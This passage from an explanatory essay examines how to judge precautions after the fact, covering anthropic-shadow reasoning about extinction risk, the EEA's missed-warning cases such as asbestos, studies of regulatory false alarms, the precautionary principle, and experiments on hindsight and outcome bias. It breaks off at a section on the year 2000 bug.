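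These exceptions give a poor forecaster an excuse for every dry winter. He can say that the precautions worked, that the weather was unusual, or that the flood is still coming. Any of these may be true, but if he would say one of them after any dry winter, nobody can check his warning, and the critics are right to give his word little weight. He can avoid this problem by saying in autumn what he expects, by when, and which smaller signs should appear first. People can then check his forecast against the height of the river in January, even if clean culverts keep the streets dry.

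### The anthropic shadow

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether humanity's long survival is evidence that disasters that kill everyone are rare. They disagree because such a disaster, unlike a flood in a town, would leave nobody to look back on it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes these risks look smaller than they are. One of their examples is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability of such an eruption in a given period, and Q the probability that humans survive it. People are alive at the end of the period either because no eruption happened, which has probability 1 − P, or because one happened and humans survived it, which has probability PQ. The probability that the survivors find an eruption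 in their past is therefore

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or 1/11. The eruption had an even chance of happening, but survivors have only a one-in-eleven chance of finding it in their records, so the risk is 5.5 times as large as it looks. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of disasters that observers could not find in their own past.

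Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, and to a well-known defence of particle accelerators. The physicists Hut and Rees had reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any accelerator could produce, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the dates at which planets form. If planet-destroying events were frequent, observers would most likely live on a planet that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Ćirković and colleagues report that this method puts the rate of one such event, a collapse of the physical vacuum, below one in a billion per year.

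Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out the evidence that survival provides. If eruptions that deadly came in every second period, humans would almost certainly have died out long ago. For example, the chance of surviving eleven periods is about 0.14% if the true rate is one eruption in every two periods and 39% if it is one in eleven, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption in those eleven periods is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, exactly the ratio that a coin landing heads once in eleven flips would give.

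The effects cancel because, once the number of eruptions is known, the true rate does not further affect whether humans survived them. If there were k eruptions, the probability of surviving them all is Qᵏ, whatever P is. The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same separate survival factor, and for a given number of eruptions its formula also peaks at the observed rate.

People who believe in the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where a catch without small fish is no evidence that the pond has none. Thomas answers that the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with what lives in the pond, whereas human survival depends heavily on how often deadly eruptions happen. He also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could study the Earth's record and conclude that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, has the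 same record and differs only in knowing that he is Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

Thomas assumes that people who know the chance of an event should match their confidence to it, as they would with a coin, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. He expects readers to dispute this, because some theories begin with a person who does not yet know who he is. If the world might contain 10 people or 100, with Jacob among them either way, learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world, where he had a one-in-ten chance of being Jacob rather than one in a hundred. His confidence can match the known chances before he learns this or afterwards, but generally not both. Thomas chooses afterwards, and thinks that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on what someone with no idea of his own identity ought to believe. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches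 a similar conclusion about the shadow and argues that it also disappears under a rival theory, on which a person's own existence favours worlds with more observers.

Thomas makes the stronger case about volcanoes and asteroids, and if he is right, critics can fairly cite humanity's long survival against claims that natural extinction risks are high. They can say much less about new technologies, which have no long record. Ten uneventful years with a new technology rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 26%, and only if the technology has not become more dangerous over that time.

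## The view that ignored warnings are the more common error

Wildavsky collected alarms that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) instead covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease, that governments were slow to act on after being warned. A second volume, published in 2013, added leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke. The agency, which supplies environmental information to EU policymakers, concluded that needless precautions are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to give the river town's council the benefit of the doubt.

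The editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did about it, what losses followed from their action or inaction, and what others could learn. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the delay before effective action usually lasted years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. Often somebody already had the necessary information, but it did not reach the people who could act, or they discounted it.

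### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. The medical evidence was still limited. According to the National Academies' *Asbestiform Fibers* (1984), the illness took so long to develop that sick workers had left the industry, and there were no figures on deaths.

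Someone could have collected those figures. The European Environment Agency notes that mortality studies were recommended between 1898 and the 1920s, and that the methods of the day were good enough to monitor workers' health, but nobody did so systematically. Britain introduced rules to control dust in asbestos factories in 1931. Three years later Thomas Legge, a former Chief Medical Inspector of Factories, wrote that opportunities to discover and prevent the disease had been "badly missed", a remark quoted at the head of Gee and Greenberg's chapter, *Asbestos*. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published evidence of extra lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the 1980s, but did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. The EU followed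 a year later.

By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and another 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers were expected in western Europe over the following 35 years. One of the dead was a 47-year-old surgeon. Damaged pipe insulation had shed blue asbestos dust in the tunnels under the London hospital where he worked.

Deane's report did not predict these cancers, so saying that Britain ignored a known killer for a hundred years overstates what officials knew. The evidence in 1898 gave them good reason to control the dust and keep records of who fell ill, but much less reason to ban asbestos. The delay after 1960 is harder to defend, though not every specialist thought a ban was the answer. Murray (1990), in *Asbestos*, still argued that the mineral had uses worth keeping if people controlled it properly.

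The agency's account of mad cow disease depends less on what people learned later. British scientists identified the disease in 1986. The government reassured the public partly by saying that cows did not appear to pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Scrapie, a related sheep disease, was a favoured explanation for the epidemic's origin, but experiments on whether cattle could catch it did not begin until 1996. Officials kept citing a lack of evidence when no one was looking for any, which was a mistake regardless of what the research later found.

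### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the 2001 volume, the editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases in which a precaution had turned out to be unnecessary. The representatives pointed to an American booklet with about 25 examples, but when the editors asked for the strongest half-dozen, those who had recommended it decided that the examples were not robust enough. The volume mentions only two possible cases, a ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the year 2000 computer bug.

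Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner followed with a more thorough search in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation, and accepted four of those claims. Most of the 88 came from a handful of works, including Wildavsky's and Mazur's. Hansen and Tickner updated the account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume.

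A case had to pass two tests to count as a "regulatory false positive". Regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Later science must have shown with "high confidence", which Hansen and Tickner put at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, and at journal articles if there were neither. When expert panels disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually rejected the claim of a false alarm.

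| Category | Cases | Why the case went there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The hazard or exposure was uncertain, or experts disputed the evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators took no action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The activity had other hazards | Nuclear power |
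| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case passed both tests | Saccharin |

The four cases were saccharin, the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, the restrictions on irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971. American regulators required makers to label saccharin as a possible cause of cancer in 1977. The US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize because officials expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest as it had the year before. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

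### What the low count measures

Hansen and colleagues sorted the cases themselves. Tickner had earlier co-written a proposal for making policy under scientific uncertainty, which the agency praised in 2001, so he was hardly neutral. That doesn't make the sorting wrong, and Hansen and Tickner published the category of every case for others to check. They concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

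Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and colleagues' criteria could count a doubtful risk as "real". When regulators set a limit, they often assume the worst, for instance about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Cox complained that Hansen and colleagues treated such assumptions as evidence that the danger existed, and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause.

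The definition matters at least as much as the sorting. Critics of precaution object both to regulating risks that don't exist and to regulating small risks heavily, but the study's definition covers only the first. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which supplied many of the cases, includes scares in which people exaggerated a very small risk. The classification of acid rain depends on this definition. Wildavsky thought acid rain did little or no harm to American forests. A 1996 federal assessment found that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner concluded from this that the risk was real, which leaves open whether the controls were worth their cost.

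Counting only cases in which regulators acted excludes other harmful false alarms. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link. This case is excluded because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout.

The study also left 32 cases undecided. Only 32 others, the 28 real risks and the four false positives, received a plain yes or no, and among those the share of false alarms is one in eight rather than one in 22. If all the undecided risks turned out to be real, the share among all 64 would fall to 6%. If none were real and regulators had acted on all of them, it would rise to 56%. The study cannot narrow this range much because it is so difficult to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's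 cancer agency had placed just one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". The cranberry scare of 1959, the first case on Wildavsky's list, was still undecided more than half a century later.

The 88 cases came from critics' complaints rather than from a list of all regulations, so none of these percentages measures how often regulators act needlessly. A needless restriction on a product that nobody missed would have drawn no complaint and so would not be among the cases.

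Hansen and Tickner think they found so few false positives partly because regulators demand strong evidence and move slowly. That is plausible, but it undercuts their conclusion that fear of false positives is misplaced. Regulators who wait for strong evidence will seldom take needless precautions. They would do so more often if they lowered the standard of proof, as Hansen and Tickner recommend. The extra false positives might be well worth accepting, but we can't tell from the past count how many there would be.

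It is also doubtful that these results carry over to other dangers. Most of the 88 cases concern chemicals, food and medicine, where harm may take decades to appear. Two of the four accepted false alarms, the flu and the maize blight, concerned threats that officials expected in a particular season, so everyone could soon see that they had not come as feared. Dangers expected at a particular time produce recognised false alarms far more readily, as with the British flood advisories. Missed warnings may also be unusually common among chemicals because a company that already sells the product has a financial reason to dispute the evidence, which nobody has with a flood. The 2013 volume blames irresponsible corporations for most of the harm in its historical chapters.

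### The warnings nobody remembers

The agency chose its fourteen cases from well-known hazards whose effects scientists now understand. All of them were missed warnings, so the collection can show how officials come to ignore correct warnings, but not what share of warnings are correct.

Suppose factory inspectors around 1900 had reported 200 suspicious dusts, of which ten proved deadly. A historian who investigates those ten will find an early warning for each. He would find the same ten warnings if the inspectors had reported 20 dusts or 2,000, but the chance that any one report was right would be 50% with 20 reports, 5% with 200 and 0.5% with 2,000. To work out that chance, he also has to find the reports that were wrong, which nobody has written books about.

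In *Hindsight bias* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that hindsight makes preventing a disaster look no more expensive than fixing the one fault that caused it. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a seal called an O-ring had lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been signs of trouble with the seals, but nobody knew beforehand which warning sign was the fatal one. Yudkowsky argues that the engineers would have needed a general policy of attending to every sign that seemed equally severe, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings.

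If a precaution against each of the 200 dusts cost £1 million, acting on them all would cost £200 million, or £20 million for each deadly dust. A historian who sees only the ten deadly dusts puts the cost at £1 million each. That lower figure can make inaction look negligent when it was only a poor bet, or even a good one. But the historian's error doesn't show that acting on every warning would have been too expensive, because £20 million is very little compared with losses on the scale of asbestos.

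Some of Yudkowsky's readers disputed his other example, the intelligence warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001. One said that the officials responsible for preventing terrorism had been actively worried about something much like what happened, and that their superiors had ignored them. Yudkowsky asked which other fifty things they had been worried about. That is a good question, but the answer matters. If there were fifty comparable warnings, he is right about the burden of acting on them all, but his critic has the stronger case if there were only two. The list of comparable risks also gets shorter as evidence builds up. In 1898 many dusts may have looked as suspicious as asbestos, but surely few did by 1960.

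The first response to a warning can also be much cheaper than full prevention. In 1900, tracking workers' health could have shown which of 200 dusts killed people, and it would have cost far less than banning them all. The agency's criticism of the asbestos years is most convincing on this point.

The European Environment Agency anticipated the charge of hindsight, saying in the 2001 volume that conclusions should rest on "the spirit of the times" and not on "the luxury of hindsight". The instruction was right but probably hard to follow, given Rachlinski's report that no known technique reliably makes jurors disregard an outcome. Several contributors had also taken part in the events they were judging. Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the chapter on asbestos, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency disclosed this and argued that it had naturally approached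 people who knew the cases well. The editors had also chosen the cases by how they turned out, a problem that would remain even if every contributor had judged perfectly by the standards of the time.

A better record would start with the warnings. Mazur came closer to this by taking his 31 cases from Edward Lawless's earlier list of public controversies, as the review in Resources explains. Mazur's sample still leaves out warnings that never became controversies.

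### The precautionary principle and its critics

The agency uses its cases to defend the precautionary principle. German scientists and officials developed it in the 1970s, when forests were dying and nobody was sure why. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

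The agency's favourite illustration dates from 1854, when cholera killed about 500 people in ten days around Golden Square in London. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of the first 83 victims had drawn water from the Broad Street pump, and on 7 September he recommended disabling it. The authorities removed the handle the next day. Most experts believed that cholera spread through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce that he had found the bacterium until thirty years later. If Snow had been wrong, some residents would have been angry about having to fetch their water elsewhere, so even a modest chance that he was right justified the step. The outbreak was already declining, so there is some doubt about how many lives removing the handle saved.

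People mean different things by the precautionary principle. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* separates a "negative" version, under which regulators simply need not wait for certainty, from "positive" versions, which prescribe how they should act and usually reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The Rio text is close to the negative version. It is hard to disagree with, but it adds little to the action threshold, which never required certainty. In *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology*, toxicologists complain that people now often invoke the principle where nobody has demonstrated a risk.

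*Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called the precautionary principle "literally incoherent". Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking risks forbids acting, doing nothing, and everything in between.

Food irradiation, which kills bacteria, is a good example from the agency's own pages. American regulators allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew permission in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. Later reviews found the food safe for consumers. In the meantime, people kept catching illnesses that irradiation might have prevented. One estimate at the time put American losses from such illnesses as high as $5.3 billion a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could also have prevented many of these illnesses. They think the 1968 decision and the saccharin label were reasonable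 given the evidence at the time. They count four precautions as false positives because they proved unneeded, though these may still have been justified.

Regulators can sometimes avoid Sunstein's dilemma by reducing one risk without increasing the other. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism, which is often fatal, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials kept nitrites legal but made producers use less and add vitamin C or a similar compound to block the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its former level, and botulism did not increase. The officials found this solution by weighing both risks, as Sunstein's objection requires. A rule based on only one risk would discourage that.

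One argument for early action doesn't depend on counting cases. Talbot Page, an economist, argued in the 1970s that when a chemical might be disastrous and its benefits are modest, wrongly clearing it does far more harm than wrongly banning it, so less evidence is needed to justify action. The National Academies answer that real cases are rarely so clear-cut, and that removing a hazard may use up scarce resources or create new dangers. Poul Harremoës, who chaired the editors of the 2001 volume, similarly conceded to edie, an environmental news service, that too much precaution can mean "lost opportunities for innovation" for society.

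Page's argument still needs an estimate of the probability of harm, which nobody can make for a harm that nobody has imagined. For such cases, the agency proposes checking for general warning signs, such as a chemical being new, lasting a long time and spreading everywhere. PCBs, the industrial chemicals that polluted the Great Lakes, had all three. A rule based on these signs would also have stopped some harmless chemicals, and regulators might never have learned which ones were harmless, because nobody would have used them widely.

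## How much knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

The European Environment Agency wanted its contributors to judge past officials by the standards of their times. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing how well people can do this. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began the research.

### Fischhoff's students

Baruch Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities short accounts of events that they probably did not know. One described a war that began in 1814 between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought well in mountains where the British commanders had little experience. Some students read only this account and estimated the chance of each of four endings. Others read it with a final sentence giving the war's outcome. Fischhoff varied that sentence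 between groups, so most of these students read a false ending.

Students who read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas without learning the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who didn't know the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

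The ending also affected which facts looked important. One fact in the account was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Hedden's defence of hindsight as reasonable learning does not fit this last result well, because the students were guessing answers that other people had actually given, and knowing an ending made their guesses worse.

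### Later attempts to repeat the results

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated the usual size of hindsight bias. According to Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, the first, from 1991, found a small but persistent effect, and the second, from 2004, found a small-to-medium one. Gordon adds that even a small effect can change many decisions when they depend on whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

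Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. With 890 participants, Chen and colleagues repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending. They found an effect of d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

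Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians in a preregistered replication and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT also lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but it used the same unusual question about symptoms of depression and may be part of the same project.

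The size of the effect with Fischhoff's materials is therefore uncertain. His stories may also be a poor guide to floods, because few readers today care who won a war in 1814, whereas a flood is usually both bad and unexpected. Gordon reports that hindsight bias tends to be stronger when an outcome is bad, and that there is some evidence it is also stronger when the outcome is unexpected.

Researchers have made fewer attempts to repeat the work on outcome bias. Baron and Hershey ran five studies, starting with the heart operation, and used money gambles as well as medical decisions. Participants rated the decider's thinking as better, and the decider as more competent, when things had turned out well. In the heart operation study, each student rated both outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, each participant saw only one, and the effect went in the same direction.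 *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports an unsuccessful preregistered attempt to repeat a related finding, that bad luck makes a decision look less ethical.

### The drawbridge in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski tested hindsight on a decision much like the river town's. They played a half-hour tape with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In it, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes in winter, when no boats need to pass. Ice and debris could catch under the bridge and dam the river. An operator kept on through the winter could raise the bridge in time, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. The tape told participants that, by Judge Hand's formula, the operator is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

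One group heard the story as a planning hearing, before anything had happened. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector recalled that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years. Six of the 25 participants in this group (24%) would have hired the operator.

A second group heard the same evidence presented as a trial. The city had decided against hiring a bridge operator. In the first winter, a barge and some ice lodged under the bridge, and a flooded bakery was now suing. The judge told participants to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Even so, 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city liable.

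A third group heard the trial with additions meant to reduce the bias. The judge warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked participants to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come, and to consider the waste of paying someone to "sit in a booth every hour of every day" watching for one. These additions had almost no effect, and 14 of 25 participants (56.0%) still found the city liable.

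The two trial groups together found against the city 33 percentage points more often than the planning group chose the operator, but the experiment was small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 11 to 54 points. The groups also differed in setting, because one was at a planning hearing and the others were at a trial. A planning committee is deciding how to spend money, whereas a jury has an injured baker in front of it and someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this explains the result, because all the groups had the same rule to apply and the trial groups gave higher probabilities of a flood.

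Those probabilities may not show how people reached their decisions. Estimates averaged 15.9% among people who favoured the operator at the hearing and 17.8% among those who found the city liable at the trials. Among those who decided the other way, they averaged 7.0% at the hearing and 6.5% at the trials. People who reached the same decision gave much the same probability, whether or not they knew about the flood. Some may have estimated the probability and then applied the rule, while others may have decided first and picked a number on the matching side of 10%.

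It is also unclear which group judged the risk correctly, because the story has no true probability of a flood. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate a danger that has never occurred. If so, part of the gap comes from complacency at the hearing rather than harshness at the trial. People who think ignoring warnings is the more common error would expect such complacency.

### From probability to blame

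Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, examined how outcomes affect blame in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that has flooded before. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but no flood came, so this year she expects none and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low, while in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

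Participants who read the deadly ending thought that a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year. They also thought her more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment. The effects on probability, negligence and blame were medium to large (d between 0.61 and 0.78), and the effect on punishment was larger (d = 1.18).

Kneer and Skoczen's statistical analysis suggests that knowing about the deaths makes a flood look more foreseeable, which makes the farmer look more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Once they accounted for judgments of foreseeability and negligence, the deaths had no significant further effect on blame. However, about two thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the deaths, which resembles outcome bias.

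The order of the steps is less certain than the steps themselves, because participants answered all the questions about one story together. Some may have blamed Ms Russel first and then chosen a probability to match. The same doubt applies to the drawbridge experiment.

In another experiment, 84 people read both endings side by side. About four in five gave the two farmers practically the same probability of a flood. Kneer and Skoczen conclude that most people do not believe the ending should change the probability, so those who let it do so when they see only one ending are making a mistake by their own standards. Only about half treated the farmers alike when it came to punishment.

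Memory plays a part in the first step of the chain. According to Roese and Vohs, learning an outcome strengthens a person's memories that fit it, but not those that don't. This mainly affects what people think they said beforehand. The belief that the outcome had to happen comes more from explaining it, and is stronger when the explanation is easier. Before an event, people can see that many causes might lead to many results, but afterwards they tend to settle on one cause for the result they know. People are likely to explain a flood this way, but a dry winter gives them much less to explain, which is a reason to expect it to distort their judgement less.

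Whether people believe they could have foreseen an outcome depends partly on self-esteem. After their own failures, people tend to say that nobody could have seen them coming. Bystanders are more likely to say they knew all along, as Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters did after he lost Israel's 1999 election. A council that failed to act one winter may therefore remember the harm as less foreseeable than it was, while a resident who watched may remember it as more foreseeable.

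### Precautions followed by no harm

Duluth and Ms Russel both failed to take a precaution, and the studies measured how harshly people judged them after harm occurred. Complaints of overreaction concern the opposite case, in which someone pays for a precaution and nothing happens. Kamin and Rachlinski did not test a version in which the city hires the operator and the winter passes without harm. Kneer and Skoczen could have tested this case, since Ms Russel had paid for protection in years without a flood, but they did not ask participants to judge that spending. The evidence on this case is very thin, and most of it has to come from studies of other questions.

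Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. The students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Likewise, residents who heard a one-in-ten forecast in autumn would probably remember a lower figure after a dry winter.

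How much lower is hard to say, but Fischhoff's other results allow a rough calculation. Reading an ending multiplied its odds by about 2 on average, with a range of 1.2 to 3.5. A one-in-ten forecast of a flood means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a dry winter. If a dry winter doubled those odds to 18 to 1, the flood would seem to have had a chance of about 5%, just below the council's 6% threshold for the watch. The multiplier for a dry winter may be smaller, though, because it was smaller for endings that already looked likely, and none of Fischhoff's endings had started above 44%. With a multiplier of 1.2, the flood would seem to have had a chance of about 8.5%, and the watch would still look worthwhile. If a flood came, the multiplier may be larger, because a flood was unlikely beforehand. With a multiplier of 3.5, a one-in-ten chance would come to look like 28%.

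Hindsight bias therefore probably does more to make inaction look negligent than to make precautions look excessive. Outcome bias might still do the latter.

Auditing provides the closest direct test. An auditor who doubts a client's figures may do extra checks, which can exceed the budget and cause a quarrel with the client. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues reported in 2016 that senior auditors marked down sceptical staff who found no error and rewarded those who found one. The council's critics treat the flood watch the same way. But an extra check can only find an existing error, not prevent one, so staff who found none are more like people who raised a false alarm than people whose precaution worked. Findings about supervisors in one profession are also weak evidence about voters or ministers.

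Research on near misses is better known, but it mostly concerns people who skipped a precaution and were lucky. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to rate a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The mission went smoothly in one version, survived a fault only by chance in another, and was destroyed by the fault in a third. Participants rated the manager about as well after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and worse after the failure. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin later found that people who knew a house had escaped damage in earlier hurricanes were less inclined to buy flood insurance.

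These results help explain why nobody reviews a decision to do nothing when no flood follows. They also suggest that a winter without floods makes people less willing to pay for the next watch, but they do not show that people think worse of the council that paid for the last one.

### "I was almost right"

People who raise alarms can also misread an uneventful outcome. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, Tetlock (1998) studied professional observers of world politics. Many of those whose forecasts had failed argued that the event they predicted had nearly happened, so they had been almost right. An expert who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days but might have succeeded.

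Experts were less willing to accept the same kind of argument when it undermined their explanation of what did happen. In those cases, when Tetlock asked whether history had nearly taken a different course, they tended to deny it. He called this defence "I was not almost wrong". Both habits were stronger among experts who preferred simple and settled explanations.

A forecaster who says the river almost flooded may be right, and gauge readings can show how close it came. Whether he counts close calls in both directions is more revealing. If he considers his flood warning almost right when the river stops an inch below the bank, he should consider it almost wrong when the river barely tops the bank.

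### Remedies

Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which researchers urged people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers or warned them about hindsight bias, and none of these reduced it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff suggests a reason: people do not realise how much an event has changed their view of the world, so they can hardly correct for the change.

A council also cannot simply rely on experts to avoid hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis found less of it among experts, but a 2004 meta-analysis, which included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and the bias.

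Making people work out how things could have gone otherwise helps more. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors learned a patient's correct diagnosis after considering several possibilities. Those who first had to give a reason each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though some bias remained. The instruction in the drawbridge trial may have failed because it asked participants only to think about other outcomes, not to state any. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, which makes the bias worse.

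Kneer and Skoczen compared two remedies using the story of Ms Russel. In one, participants estimated the chance of a flood before they learned the ending. In the other, they saw both endings and were then told which had happened. The table gives the effect of the deadly ending, measured by d, without and with each remedy.

| Judgement | Estimating the chance first | Seeing both endings |
|---|---|---|
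| Chance of a flood | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.29 |
| Ms Russel's reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 → 0.49 | 0.83 → 0.22 |
| Negligence | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.60 → 0.12 |
| Blame | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.94 → 0.48 |
| Punishment | 1.18 → 0.83 | 1.22 → 0.44 |

Every effect in the first column shrank a little, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Seeing both endings worked better, significantly reducing the effects for Ms Russel's reasons, negligence and punishment. A reviewer of the flood watch could use this method by writing an account of a winter in which the river rose and reading it alongside an account of what actually happened.

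According to Kneer and Skoczen, the best way to reduce the bias was to have an expert state how likely the flood had been beforehand. This suggests that keeping dated forecasts could help, though outcome bias can persist even when people know the odds. A forecast also helps only if people trust it, and critics of a precaution often dispute the forecast itself.

The surest remedy is to keep the outcome from the person judging. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear what happened. They think splitting trials may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but jurors would still guess from the lawsuit that there had been an accident.

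Israeli military intelligence avoids this difficulty with a training exercise, according to colleagues of Gordon's who had served in it. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, and many Israelis still regard the failure to foresee the attack as a gross blunder. In the exercise, trainee officers read reports much like those available before the war, altered just enough to hide their origin, and estimate the chance of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict it. Gordon had no published figures for the exercise, and it cannot show whether the officers of 1973 should have gathered better information. But a town could test its own decision the same way, by disguising the forecasts and cost estimates from the autumn and asking officials elsewhere whether they would have paid for the watch.

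## Whether the precaution prevented the harm: the year 2000 bug and the ozone layer

Sending disguised forecasts to officials elsewhere could show a town whether its flood watch was reasonable, but not whether the watch prevented a flood. That requires estimating what would have happened without the watch. People have tried to make this kind of estimate for two famous precautions, with very different success. Before the year 2000, companies and governments repaired their computers. Few computers failed, and people still disagree about whether most of the repairs were needed. From 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone. The ozone layer survived, and scientists have little doubt that the phase-out was the reason.

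### Two digits for the year

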